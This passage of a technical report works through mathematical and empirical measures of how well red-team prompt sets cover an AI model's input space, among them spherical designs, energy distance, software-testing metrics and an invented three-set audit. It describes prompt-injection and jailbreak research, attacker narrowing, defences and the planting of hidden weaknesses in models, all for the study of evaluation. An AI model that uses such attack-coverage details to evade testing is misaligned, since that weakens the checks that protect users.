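b_ℓ = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P_ℓ(xᵢ·xⱼ),

where the sum includes each point paired with itself. The points form a t-design exactly when b₁, …, b_t are all zero. P_ℓ is the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ for the sphere, which is a Gegenbauer polynomial scaled so that P_ℓ(1) = 1. In n dimensions the first three are

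- P₁(u) = u
- P₂(u) = (nu² − 1)/(n − 1)
- P₃(u) = ((n + 2)u³ − 3u)/(n − 1).

The test works because b_ℓ is proportional to a sum of squared errors, one for each building-block polynomial of degree ℓ. Each error is the difference between the polynomial's average over the points and its average over the sphere. Therefore b_ℓ is never negative, and it is zero only if all the averages over the points are exact. It equals 1 when all the points coincide. A formula that Womersley gives implies that b_ℓ averages 1/N for N random points, so N × b_ℓ is the ratio of a prompt set's b_ℓ to the average for the same number of random points.

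*Almost tight spherical 2e-designs* (Glazyrin and Nozaki, 2026) states the same test in terms of powers of inner products. In a t-design, the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)^k must be 0 for odd k up to t. For even k up to t, it must match the average for two random points, which is 1/n for k = 2 and 3/(n(n + 2)) for k = 4.

### Degree 1 and degree 2

At degree 1, b₁ is the average cosine, which equals ‖μ‖², where μ is the mean embedding. A set passes if μ is zero, which means the prompts don't lean in any direction on average.

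At degree 2, the prompts must also spread equally in every direction. For a unit vector v, the average of (x·v)² measures how far the prompts extend along v, counting both ends. In a 2-design this average is 1/n for every v. To measure the departure, let M = (1/N) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_n that add up to 1. Then

b₂ = n/(n − 1) × [(λ₁ − 1/n)² + … + (λ_n − 1/n)²].

Two opposite points have b₁ = 0 but b₂ = 1, the worst possible value, so b₂ detects opposite clumps that average cosine misses. The six corners of an octahedron have b₁ = b₂ = 0. Adding six copies of one corner raises both values to 0.25, three times the average for 12 random points.

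Text embeddings fail the balance test by a wide margin. Even the shortest mean vector that Ren and colleagues measured gives a b₁ about 360 times the average for 10,000 random points. A set of 10,000 prompts in 768 dimensions with a mean of zero but an effective dimension of 16 would still have a b₂ of 0.061, about 600 times the average for random points.

### How many points a design needs

Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel proved that a t-design in n dimensions has at least this many points:

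- (n + k − 1 choose k) + (n + k − 2 choose k − 1) if t = 2k
- 2 × (n + k − 1 choose k) if t = 2k + 1

Here (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a.

| Degree t | 3 dimensions | 16 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 17 | 769 |
| 3 | 6 | 32 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 9 | 152 | 296,064 |
| 5 | 12 | 272 | 590,592 |
| 6 | 16 | 952 | 76 million |

A set of 10,000 prompts in 768 dimensions can therefore be at most a 3-design. *Fixed-strength spherical designs* (Dillon, 2025) gives a short proof of the bound for even degrees. On the sphere in 768 dimensions, the polynomials of degree at most 2 form a space with 296,064 dimensions. If there are fewer points than that, some nonzero polynomial in this space is zero at all of them. Its square has degree at most 4 and averages zero over the points, but its average over the sphere is positive, so the points are not a 4-design.

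The proof also shows how a red team could be badly misled. If the model's chance of failing at each point of the sphere were f², scaled so that its largest value is 1, none of the 10,000 prompts would ever produce a failure, although almost every other point would have some chance of one.

A 4-design in 768 dimensions needs at least 296,066 points, two more than the bound. Boyvalenkov and Stoyanova (2020) note that a 4-design in n > 2 dimensions can meet the bound exactly only if n = (2m + 1)² − 3 for some whole number m, and 768 does not have this form. Glazyrin and Nozaki proved that no 4-design above two dimensions has exactly one point more than the bound. They also showed that the smallest 4-design on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions has 12 points, compared with a bound of 9.

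Bondarenko, Radchenko and Viazovska (2010) proved in *Optimal asymptotic bounds for spherical designs* that for every d there is a constant C_d such that S^d has a t-design with exactly N points whenever N ≥ C_d·t^d. The lower bound on the number of points also grows like t^d for fixed d, so the exponent cannot be improved.

Their proof divides the sphere into N cells of equal area and puts a point in each. For every polynomial, it moves the points in directions that increase the polynomial until its average over them is positive. A theorem from topology then guarantees that one of the resulting arrangements is a design. The argument works only if the cells are so small that a polynomial changes little across each one, which takes an enormous number of cells in high dimensions.

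Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spherical $t$-Designs on $\mathbb S^2$ with $54t^2$ Points*, calculate that the proof requires C_d > (108·d·K_d)^d, where the constant K_d limits the width of the cells. On the ordinary sphere, C_d must therefore exceed 746,496, while their sharper argument needs only 54t² points. K_d is at least π, because a single cell would be the whole sphere, which has width π. With d = 767, this makes C_d greater than 10^4,000. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a design of any practical size, even for t = 1, where two opposite points are enough.

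The theorem covers a fixed dimension and a growing degree, whereas a red team works in a high dimension with a low degree. Dillon found no published research on how the size of designs grows in that case. Direct constructions give much smaller designs than the theorem does. *A construction of spherical $5$-designs with $O(d^2)$ points* (2026) gives explicit 5-designs with at most 72n² points in n dimensions, or about 42 million in 768 dimensions. But a red team can't write a prompt to land on a chosen point of the sphere, so it couldn't use such a construction even with the budget for 42 million prompts.

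### A balanced set with large holes

Let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. In 768 dimensions, the 1,536 points ±e_i are the corners of a high-dimensional octahedron. Each point has its opposite in the set, so all polynomial terms of degree 1 or 3 average to zero, as they do over the sphere. The average of each squared coordinate is 2/1,536 = 1/768, and the average product of two different coordinates is 0. Both match the averages over the sphere, so the points form a 3-design, and no 3-design in 768 dimensions has fewer points.

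The direction (1, …, 1)/√768 has a cosine of 1/√768, or 0.036, with every e_i and a negative cosine with every −e_i, so it is 87.9° from the nearest point of the design. The empty cap around it contains about 16% of the sphere. Changing the signs of its coordinates gives 2^768 directions, more than 10^231, and each is the centre of an empty cap of the same size.

The design has some advantage over random points because it never leaves a hemisphere empty. By the coin-toss rule for empty hemispheres, 1,536 random points in 768 dimensions do so half of the time. But a typical location is about 83° from the nearest point with either set.

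Womersley reports a result by V. A. Yudin that, in a fixed dimension, the covering radius of any t-design is at most a constant times 1/t. Adding points strengthens this guarantee only if it raises the degree t.

For degree 3 we can derive an exact limit. Take any unit vector y, let u_j = x_j·y, and let s be the largest of these cosines. In a 3-design, the averages of u_j, u_j² and u_j³ are 0, 1/n and 0. No term of the form

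(s − u_j)(u_j + 1/√n)²

is negative, so neither is their average. Multiplying out the brackets gives an average of 2(s − 1/√n)/n, so s is at least 1/√n. Every location therefore has a point of the design at that cosine or closer, and the points ±e_i cover the sphere exactly as poorly as a 3-design can.

*On polarization of spherical codes and designs* (2022) lists limits of this kind that Fazekas and Levenshtein derived for degrees 1 to 5. The following angles are the farthest any location can be from the nearest point of the design, according to these limits.

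| Degree t | 3 dimensions | 16 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| 2 | 70.5° | 86.4° | 89.9° |
| 3 | 54.7° | 75.5° | 87.93° |
| 4 | 46.4° | 72.7° | 87.86° |
| 5 | 39.2° | 65.9° | 86.4° |

In 768 dimensions, going from degree 3 to degree 5 takes at least 590,592 points instead of 1,536 and improves the guarantee by only 1.5°.

The test can also miss duplicates. Two copies of a design are still a design, because copying every point leaves all averages unchanged. A team that sent each of 1,536 perfectly balanced prompts ten times would have 15,360 prompts and the same scores. The test can miss near-duplicates too, since Womersley points out that the union of a design and a rotated copy is a design, and that a very small rotation puts points of the two copies arbitrarily close together. The test detects duplication only when it is uneven, as with the six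 extra copies of one corner of the octahedron.

### What a design would certify

Suppose the model's chance of failing on a prompt depends only on the prompt's embedding x, and call this chance h(x). If h is a polynomial of degree at most t, then its average over any t-design equals its average over the sphere. For example, if h(x) = 0.1 + 0.05(x·v), the risk rises steadily along v, and every 1-design has an average risk of 10%. A degree-2 polynomial can also describe a risk that depends on a combination of two features, such as role play and a medical subject.

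Real failures often have much sharper boundaries. Along any great circle, a polynomial of degree t is a sum of sine and cosine waves that complete at most t cycles. If it stays between 0 and 1, as a probability must, it can't go from 0 to 1 in less than 180°/t. Frias's instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug are 16° apart, so if a model always handled one safely and always failed on the other, h would need degree at least 12. By the lower bound above, a 12-design in 768 dimensions has at least 3 × 10^14 points. In 16 dimensions the bound is only about 70,000, but the prompts would have to fill that smaller sphere evenly.

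If h has a sharper boundary than the design's degree allows, the measured rate can be badly wrong. Suppose a model fails on everything inside the empty cap around (1, …, 1)/√768 and nowhere else. The true failure rate is 16%, but the 3-design ±e_i gives 0%. Even an exact average would be of little use for a rare failure. If a model fails only within 20° of one attack, its average failure rate over the sphere is practically zero, however often attackers use that attack.

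The method remains impractical in high dimensions even if we assume that risk changes gradually. If h changes by at most L per radian, a bound given by Brauchart and Grabner limits the error of a 2t-design to 6dL/t. With d = 767 and L = 1, reducing this limit to 10 percentage points requires a design of degree 92,040.

A set that isn't quite a design still comes with a guarantee, which Dillon derives from the pairwise test. For polynomials of degree up to 2, the error in the average is at most ε times the polynomial's standard deviation over the sphere, where

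ε² = h₁b₁ + h₂b₂.

Here h₁ = 768 and h₂ = 295,295 are the numbers of independent polynomials of degree 1 and degree 2. For 10,000 random points, b₁ and b₂ are each about 0.0001, so ε is about 5.4. The average of the worst polynomial could therefore be wrong by more than five standard deviations. But for any function chosen before the points, including one with sharp boundaries, the typical error is only 0.01 standard deviations. Drawing prompts at random from the target is therefore a better way to estimate an average failure rate than trying to make them a design.

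### Comparing moments with a reference sample

The useful part of the theory is its division of imbalance by degree, which also works when the target is a reference sample instead of the sphere. Let X stand for the prompts and Y for the reference texts. For each degree k, define

T_k = mean (X·X′)^k + mean (Y·Y′)^k − 2 × mean (X·Y)^k,

where X′ and Y′ are second draws from the same groups. If T₁, …, T_t are all zero, every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average over the prompts as over the reference texts. Substituting the series for distance into the energy distance E gives

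E = √2 × (T₁/2 + T₂/8 + T₃/16 + …).

A difference in means therefore counts four times as much in E as an equal value of T₂. Computing T₁ and T₂ separately shows whether a large energy distance comes from the average prompt being in the wrong place or from the prompts spreading in the wrong directions.

To find those directions, a team can compare the first and second moments:

1. Compute the mean embeddings μ_X and μ_Y. The difference μ_X − μ_Y is the direction in which the prompts lean compared with the reference texts.
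2. Compute the matrices M_X and M_Y, the averages of xxᵀ over the prompts and over the reference texts, and subtract to get Δ = M_X − M_Y.
3. Find the eigenvectors of Δ. A positive eigenvalue means that the prompts extend further along that direction than the reference texts do, and a negative one means that they extend less far.
4. For each of the largest positive and negative eigenvalues, read the prompts and reference texts with the highest and lowest values of x·v, where v is the eigenvector.

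The eigenvalues of Δ sum to zero because all the embeddings have length 1, so too much spread in some directions comes with too little in others. If the two groups' means differ greatly, the leading eigenvector may only reflect that difference. Replacing M_X and M_Y with covariance matrices, which subtract each group's mean, avoids this, although the eigenvalues of their difference no longer have to sum to zero.

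In this invented example, a person has read the texts at the ends of three directions and labelled them.

| Direction | Mean of x·v, prompts | Mean of x·v, reference | Mean of (x·v)², prompts | Mean of (x·v)², reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Formal or slang | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Medical | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The prompts have too much fraud and too little medicine, and both problems appear in the means. The imbalance in style appears only in the second moments, because half of the prompts are very formal and half are full of slang, while most reference texts are in between. The team could write more medical prompts and some in an ordinary style.

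With 768 directions, the largest eigenvalue will be above zero even if both groups come from the same distribution. Shuffling the labels, as for the energy distance, shows how large it gets by chance. The team can also find the directions with half of the texts and check them on the other half. These checks will still miss small gaps. If a subject makes up 0.05% of the target, leaving it out changes the average of (x·v)² by at most about 0.0005 in any direction. There can also be holes when the moments match. For example, the points ±e_i have holes between them but match the moments of the whole sphere up to degree 3.

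If a team whitens its prompts with their own mean and covariance, the result is usually close to a 2-design by construction, however narrow the set. If there are exactly 769 prompts and they vary in all 768 dimensions, whitening turns them into a regular simplex, in which every pair has a cosine of −1/768. A regular simplex is an exact 2-design, so the whitened set is one even if all 769 prompts are rewordings of one attack.

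Whitening both groups with the reference sample's mean and covariance avoids the problem. The reference texts then have a variance of 1 in every direction, so each eigenvalue of the prompts' covariance, computed before rescaling to length 1, is the ratio of the prompts' variance to the reference sample's along that eigenvector. For example, an eigenvalue of 4 means that the prompts have four times the reference sample's variance in that direction. The ratios are reliable only for the leading directions.

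## Whether the scores track the failures that testing finds

A coverage score is useful to a red team if prompt sets with better scores find more distinct failures. Nobody appears to have tested this directly for red-team prompts, but software engineers have studied the same question about test inputs for more than twenty years.

### How software testers measure spread

Adaptive random testing, which runs whichever candidate input is farthest from those already run, dates from 2001. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, trace it to several researchers' independent observation that the inputs that make a program fail tend to cluster. If they do, the neighbours of an input that passed will probably pass too, so it is better to test inputs farther away.

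How much this helps depends on the shape of the failing region. Huang and colleagues describe failures that form a solid block, a narrow strip or scattered points. If they are scattered, the distance from a passed test carries little information. Earlier studies of ordinary programs found blocks and strips more often than points, but nobody knows which pattern jailbreaks form in an embedding. *AutoPI* describes successful prompt injections as filling regions, one per technique, and treats defining those regions as an open problem. Failures that depend on a single word, such as a lethal dose in place of a safe one, would probably look more like scattered points.

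Software testers also have their own versions of discrepancy and dispersion. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the discrepancy of a set of tests T as

max_i | |T_i|/|T| − |D_i|/|D| |,

where D is the set of all valid inputs, D₁, …, D_m are randomly chosen parts of it, and T_i contains the tests that fall in D_i. This is worst-case discrepancy with random regions in place of caps. It checks only m regions (1,000 in their study), so it can miss the worst one.

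Dispersion in this field is the largest nearest-neighbour distance within the set:

max_t min_{t′≠t} dist(t, t′).

Dispersion is the largest distance from any test to its nearest neighbour among the other tests. The covering radius instead measures from every point in the input space, so it can detect an empty region and dispersion can't. Testers count a smaller dispersion as better. Ten prompts spaced 1° apart on a circle have a dispersion of 1° but a covering radius of 175.5°, the distance from the middle of the gap they leave to the nearest prompt. Four prompts spaced 90° apart have a dispersion of 90° and a covering radius of 45°, so the bunched set scores better on dispersion despite leaving a much larger gap. Some mathematicians use "dispersion" for the covering radius itself, so a published dispersion figure is hard to interpret without its formula.

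### A study of 912 software faults

Qin and colleagues measured how well such scores predict the number of faults that a set of tests finds. They used eight highly configurable programs, including grep, Drupal and the Linux kernel. Each test assigns a value to every setting. For each program they varied the first 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the settings, which gave 32 scenarios. In each scenario they generated up to 100 test suites of every size from 2 to 50, first at random and then by adaptive random testing. The paper gives a total of 295,624 suites, but its figures for the eight programs add up to 270,424.

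The faults in five of the programs were small artificial changes to the code, such as a deleted statement. The faults in the other three were real bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed.

Combination coverage, which doesn't use distances, did best. It is the share of valid combinations of values for λ settings that appear in at least one test. In the paper's example, a system has three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases, and one combination of operating system, browser and network is forbidden. That leaves 34 valid configurations, which contain 37 different pairs of values. One test covers six pairs, and nine well-chosen tests cover all 37.

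The next table gives the average R² between each score and the share of faults found. R² is the squared correlation, so 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The study's names for the scores are in brackets where they differ from the names used here.

| Score | Random suites | Adaptive suites |
|---|---|---|
| Combination coverage, three settings at a time | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Discrepancy (20 scenarios only) | 0.534 | 0.568 |
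| Balance of each setting's values ("divergence") | 0.481 | 0.405 |
| Mean distance to several nearest tests ("novelty") | 0.388 | 0.565 |
| Mean distance to the nearest test ("diversity") | 0.275 | 0.525 |
| Dispersion | 0.188 | 0.487 |
| Mean pairwise distance ("similarity") | 0.028 | 0.467 |

Qin and colleagues explain why groups of three settings work well. Even small suites soon cover nearly all single values and pairs, so scores based on them stop distinguishing between suites. Groups of five or six settings have so many combinations that every suite covers only a tiny share. Most software faults also involve few settings. Earlier research they cite found that testing all pairs detects over 70% of faults and testing all triples detects about 90%.

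Combination coverage's lead over discrepancy is smaller than it appears. Computing discrepancy exceeded the study's 24-hour limit in 12 scenarios, all from the three largest programs. In the 20 scenarios where it finished, combination coverage averaged 0.558 and discrepancy 0.534 for random suites, while for adaptive suites the averages were 0.560 and 0.568. Combination coverage also had an advantage because the study tried six group sizes and reported the best.

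In the remaining 12 scenarios, combination coverage, which counts combinations of values, is bound to do well because of how the study defines a fault. Each real bug in the study's collection is described by certain combinations of values, and any test that contains one of them detects the bug.

Suite size may explain much of the rest. If every setting is yes or no, any three settings have eight combinations, and a random test contains each combination with probability 1/8. Five tests then cover about 49% of the combinations, and 20 tests cover about 93%. If 5% of inputs trigger a fault, five tests find it 23% of the time and 20 tests find it 64% of the time. Coverage and faults found would therefore rise together with suite size even if the choice of tests made no difference. The study appears to pool suites of all sizes, and its main comparison doesn't show how well the number of tests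 alone would predict faults.

R² also doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. Adaptive random testing starts with tests that are far apart and then has to place later ones closer together, so larger suites tend to find more faults but have smaller mean distances. The 0.467 for mean pairwise distance may therefore come mostly from a negative correlation, when a tester would want a positive one.

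For random suites, mean pairwise distance was almost useless, partly because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of tests. Like average cosine, it also ignores which values appear together. For a single setting, the chance that two tests drawn with replacement differ is 1 − Σ p_v², where p_v is the share of tests with value v. Mean distance averages this chance over the settings, so it depends only on how often each value appears. With yes-or-no settings, a suite split evenly between "all yes" and "all no" scores as well as one that contains every combination.

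Results also varied widely between programs. Excluding a scenario with only six suites, the R² of combination coverage for random suites ranged from 0.04 in one scenario for gzip, a compression program, to 0.95 in one for grep. A score that predicts failures well for one chatbot could therefore predict them poorly for another.

Combination coverage is still worth borrowing, because it needs only labels. Suppose a red team labels each prompt with one of 10 harms, 10 techniques, 5 languages and 3 conversation lengths. There are 1,500 full combinations but only 275 pairs of labels from different categories. Covering every pair takes at least 100 prompts, since there are 100 pairs of harm and technique and each prompt covers only one of them. The team can then use embeddings to check how varied the prompts are within each combination.

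### EmbDivBench: do the scores respond to spread at all?

Before asking whether a score predicts failures, it is worth checking that it measures spread correctly. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, built a benchmark called EmbDivBench for this purpose. It tests 21 scores on three properties:

- Variety is the number of categories in a set.
- Balance is how evenly the texts are divided among the categories.
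- Disparity is how different the categories are from one another.

For each property, they built sequences of five sets of 10,000 points in which only that property changes. One version uses points from artificial clusters in 384 dimensions. The other uses embeddings of Wikipedia sentences, with article topics as the categories and broader subject areas as groups of categories. To lower disparity, for example, they kept 50 topics but took them from 10 subject areas instead of 50.

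The result for each score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the score puts all five sets in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. Swapping two neighbouring sets lowers it from 1 to 0.9. Su and colleagues repeated every test with five random selections of data and averaged the results.

None of the 21 scores isolated one property, which required a correlation of at least 0.9 with that property and between −0.2 and 0.2 with the other two. A rise in any of these scores could therefore come from new subjects, better balance or more distant subjects, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

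On the artificial data, six scores had mean correlations of at least 0.9 on all three properties, with little variation between runs. No score met that standard on real text. Graph Entropy came closest, averaging 0.88 over the three properties, while the Vendi score averaged 0.77. Mean pairwise distance was one of the six, but its average correlation was about half as high on real text. The version tested uses cosine distance, 1 − x·y, so it equals one minus the average cosine. The result isn't direct evidence against mean straight-line distance, which avoids the worst fault of average cosine.

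The benchmark's "Energy" score is minus the average of 1/(1 − x·y) over all pairs. Since ‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − x·y), this is the mean Riesz penalty with s = 2, up to sign and a constant factor. It isn't one of the six scores that did well on artificial data. On real text, the best of the eight distance-based scores was the mean distance to the nearest text, with an average correlation of 0.82, so the Energy score's average was at most that.

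Exact duplicates probably distort the energy results on real text. The smallest distance was zero in nearly all the Wikipedia sets, and the energy calculation uses a constant of 10^−12, presumably to avoid dividing by zero. One duplicate pair would then add about 10^12 to the total, while the other 50 million pairs together would add roughly 50 million. The energy would mostly reflect the number of repeated sentences, so a red team should remove exact duplicates before computing it.

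Graph Entropy has a weakness that matters for red-teaming. For each text i, it divides the distance to every other text by the sum of those distances, which gives shares f_ij, and then computes

−Σ_j f_ij ln f_ij.

The score is the total over all texts. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, so 100 rewordings all 0.05 apart get the same score as 100 unrelated prompts all 1 apart. In both cases every share is 1/99, which gives the highest possible score. A team that had tried one idea 100 times could therefore get the maximum on the score that performed best on the benchmark.

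The choice of embedding model changed the results too. On disparity, Graph Entropy had a correlation of 0.80 with MiniLM embeddings but only 0.50 with embeddings from a much larger Qwen model. Su and colleagues recommend the length of the minimum spanning tree for disparity because it performed more consistently across embedding models. Their categories are imperfect, since about 18% of the sentences they checked by hand were not recognisably about their assigned topic. The benchmark contains no failures, so a high score on it shows only that a measure responds to changes in subject matter.

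### Embedding variety and attack success

*RedTopic* compares nine earlier red-teaming methods and finds little correlation between their attack success rates and how varied their prompts are in wording or sentence embeddings. Methods with higher success rates tended to cover a narrower range of topics. This is weak evidence against using embedding variety to measure coverage, because a success rate doesn't count distinct failures.

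A more informative test in the paper compares sets of prompts that put many harmful topics into one template with sets that put one topic into many templates. The scores below are average cosine distances from each prompt to the nearest other prompts. One column uses a general sentence embedding, and the other uses an embedding from Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful conversations.

| Prompt sets | Sentence embedding | Llama Guard |
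|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Many templates, one topic | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Many templates, many topics | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The sentence embedding gave two of the three single-topic sets far higher scores than any of the sets that put many topics into one template. A team that used this embedding to measure coverage of harms could improve its score by finding new templates for the same request. Llama Guard ranked the sets correctly by topic, but two other safety classifiers didn't cleanly separate the single-topic sets from the many-topic ones. *RedTopic* trains its own attacker with the Llama Guard score as a reward, so the attacker's high score on that measure is partly a result of the training.

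*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* makes a similar objection about attack strategies. Its alternative, like *AutoPI*'s, is to sort attacks by strategy and count the kinds.

### Counting techniques instead

Technique coverage is the share of a list of attack techniques for which at least one attempt succeeded. *AutoPI* uses a list of prompt-injection techniques with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, its full method succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, or at least 31 of the 34. No rival attacker exceeded 65%, or 22 techniques. Yet with one embedding model, a rival's injections had a larger mean distance than those of the full method, so which attacker appears to have explored more widely depends on whether we measure technique coverage or embedding variety.

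Success rates and counts of distinct vulnerabilities can also rank searches differently. *AutoPI* cites a comparison from *ASPIRE* between a search that only refined attacks that already worked and one that only looked for new ones. The refining search succeeded in 45.5% of its attempts and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while the exploring search succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

The same is true of defences. In *ASPIRE*'s tests, the defence PI-Guard reduced the success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting did. But it removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

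These results favour counting kinds of attack over counting successes. They don't show that a list of techniques is better than an embedding, because the list also defines what counts as a distinct finding. If a red team counts two failures as distinct only when they come from different techniques, technique coverage will predict the number of distinct failures perfectly.

*AutoPI*'s advantage on this measure is also partly circular, because its attacker tries every entry on the list. Whether it scores 90% or 50% depends largely on the target model. The rival attackers weren't given the list and may have found attacks that the list doesn't distinguish. *AutoPI* uses the same labelling procedure for every attacker, which removes one possible source of bias, but the labels still come from that list.

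The percentage depends on how finely the list divides techniques. Suppose an attacker succeeds with 17 of 34 techniques, or 50%. If someone splits each of the 17 failed techniques into three, the same attacks cover 17 of 68, or 25%. Real injections also tend to combine techniques. The research behind *AutoPI*'s list found that a typical hand-collected template used three techniques from two classes, so someone has to decide whether such a template covers one entry or three.

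*AutoPI* reports covering 25% to 400% more classes than its rivals against Claude Haiku 5.5. There are only six classes, so a difference of a few classes can produce a large percentage. The reported figures are consistent with *AutoPI* covering five classes, the best rival covering four and the worst covering one.

### Attackers that narrow during training

Attackers that learn to repeat themselves are better evidence that coverage matters. According to *AutoPI*, the attacker RL-Hammer usually ended up repeating a single pattern, and OpenAI's GPT-Red came to rely on a few similar strategies after training against only one defender. In another system, PIMiner, two of seven strategies supplied about 80% of the examples that guide new attacks.

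This can harm models trained on such attacks. *AutoPI* describes an experiment that trained a model to resist attacks clustered on two templates. Attacks from a family missing from the training then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. In a separate study of jailbreaks, models resisted unseen attacks better when the same number of training examples covered more attack skills. These experiments measure success on attacks outside the training set, which makes them less circular than counting entries on a list. However, they test how varied attacks help training, and a set that is good for training may not be the best one for finding failures.

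Google's tests suggest that a general search can leave a serious weakness largely unexplored. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a single family of techniques, the model withstood it in only 36% of the same scenarios. The general attacker could in principle have found the same attacks, so it must have spent too little effort on that family.

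### A test that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to plant known weaknesses in a model, as software testers plant faults in code. Researchers would then run many prompt sets against the model and see which coverage score best predicts how many weaknesses each set finds. *RACC*'s experiments with added harms and rewordings are similar, but they measure how the coverage score changes rather than how many weaknesses the prompts reveal.

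1. Choose a model that resists most attacks and train it to fail under, for example, 100 specified conditions. The model can signal each failure with its own harmless code word, so nobody has to generate dangerous text or rely on a fallible judge.
2. Collect at least 100 prompt sets of equal size from different sources, including people, automated attackers and sets padded with rewordings. The people and programs that write them must not know the weaknesses.
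3. Compute every score before running the prompts. Include simple baselines, such as the number of distinct words.
4. Run the prompts and count how many of the 100 weaknesses each set reveals.
5. Compute the rank correlation between each score and that count.
6. Repeat with other weaknesses and another target model.

The choice of weaknesses could decide the result in advance. If the researchers define each weakness as a cap in an embedding, embedding scores will have an advantage, and if they take the weaknesses from a list of techniques, technique coverage will. Several people should therefore write the conditions without seeing the embeddings or the list. Some conditions should concern subjects, some techniques, some combinations of the two, and some small edits such as a changed dose. Reporting results separately for each kind would show where a score works, which an overall average could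 hide.

The planted weaknesses must also be hard enough to find. Qin and colleagues replaced the standard faults for five of their programs because tests detected 60% of them on average, which made it hard to tell good suites from bad ones. They also removed artificial changes that did not affect the program's behaviour. Researchers should likewise confirm that at least one prompt triggers each planted weakness and that few prompt sets find nearly all of them.

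The number of prompt sets matters as much as the number of prompts. With 20 sets, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, too wide to tell a useful score from a nearly useless one. With 100 sets, it runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. To compare two scores, researchers should use the same prompt sets for both and resample the sets to see how often the ranking of the scores changes.

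A red team without the resources for this can run a simpler version on old records. It can divide past prompts by author, tool or week, draw sets of equal size from each group, and compare each set's score with the number of distinct failures it found. The people who diagnosed the failures should decide which ones are distinct. If the team groups the failures by their embeddings instead, the embedding scores will track the failure counts partly because both depend on embeddings.

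## A worked audit of three prompt sets, and how to report it

Different coverage scores can rank the same prompt sets in opposite orders, even when no one has made a mistake. The audit below is invented, and its numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

### Three prompt sets and eight topics

A red team has a reference sample of 8,000 requests, with 1,000 on each of eight topics: fraud, hate speech, violence, weapons, privacy, malware, medical advice and overdoses. Its embedding reflects only the topic. Any two texts on the same topic have a cosine similarity of 0.7, so they are √0.6 ≈ 0.775 apart. Any two on different topics have a cosine similarity of 0.2, so they are √1.6 ≈ 1.265 apart. Real cosines would vary from pair to pair.

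The team wants to compare three sets of 2,800 prompts:

- Set A has 65% of its prompts on fraud and 5% on each of the other seven topics.
- Set B has 400 prompts on each of the first seven topics and none on overdoses.
- Set C has 350 prompts on every topic, but all of them use the same role-play template.

To find the energy distance from the reference sample, let p_i be the share of prompts on topic i and q_i the share of reference texts. A random prompt and a random reference text share a topic with probability Σ p_i q_i, and sharing a topic brings them 1.265 − 0.775 = 0.490 closer. Their mean distance is therefore 1.265 − 0.490 × Σ p_i q_i. The mean distance between two prompts has Σ p_i² in place of Σ p_i q_i, and between two reference texts it has Σ q_i². In the energy distance the 1.265 terms cancel, which leaves

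E = 0.490 × Σ (p_i − q_i)².

For set A the sum is 0.525² + 7 × 0.075² = 0.315, so E is 0.154. For set B it is 7 × (1/7 − 1/8)² + (1/8)² = 0.0179, so E is 0.009. Set C matches the reference sample exactly, so its E is 0.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C | Random draws from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy distance | 0.154 | 0.009 | 0 | up to 0.0002 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.049 | 1.195 | 1.204 | 1.204 |
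| Relative covering radius | 0.775 | 1.265 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Techniques that worked | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 | – |
| Attack success rate | 7.5% | 6.0% | 31% | – |

The last column shows what 2,800 random draws from the target would score. Its first entry is roughly the 95th percentile of the null range.

Set B has a much lower energy distance than set A, and with it a much lower cap discrepancy. Set A has the smaller covering radius, because B has no prompts near the overdose requests. In Su and colleagues' terms, A has more variety and B has better balance.

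The eight topics in this example are equally common and equally far apart, so the energy distance equals 1.204 minus the mean pairwise distance. The two measures therefore agree, but their agreement isn't additional evidence.

### Choosing between the rankings

Set A can give a better estimate of the model's overall failure rate on the target, even though set B's proportions are closer to the target's. Suppose the model fails on every overdose request and on nothing else, so its true failure rate is 12.5%. Set B would give 0%, because it contains no overdose requests. Set A would give 5%, but the team could correct this by computing the failure rate for each topic and averaging the eight rates equally, which gives 12.5%.

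The correction reduces precision. If the topics have similar failure rates, the reweighted set A is about as informative as 1,270 evenly spread prompts. Reweighting cannot correct for a topic that has no prompts in set B. Kaur points out more generally that a clean result on one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, because all the failures could lie in regions the test hardly sampled.

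The covering radius is the right score for finding untested topics. The 1,000 reference texts farthest from their nearest prompt in set B are all about overdoses, so the team knows to write prompts on that topic next. Set A is therefore the better starting point for most purposes, if the team has recorded the topic of each prompt. Set B is better only if nobody will reweight the results and overdoses don't matter to the person using them.

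Set C has the best value in the first three rows and the highest attack success rate, 31%, but it shows only that one template works. If the developer blocked that template, the rate might fall to zero, and the team would still know nothing about the other 19 techniques. The embedding ignores technique, so no score computed from it could reveal that set C uses only one template. A second embedding of the same prompts, with their goals masked, would put all of set C at nearly one point.

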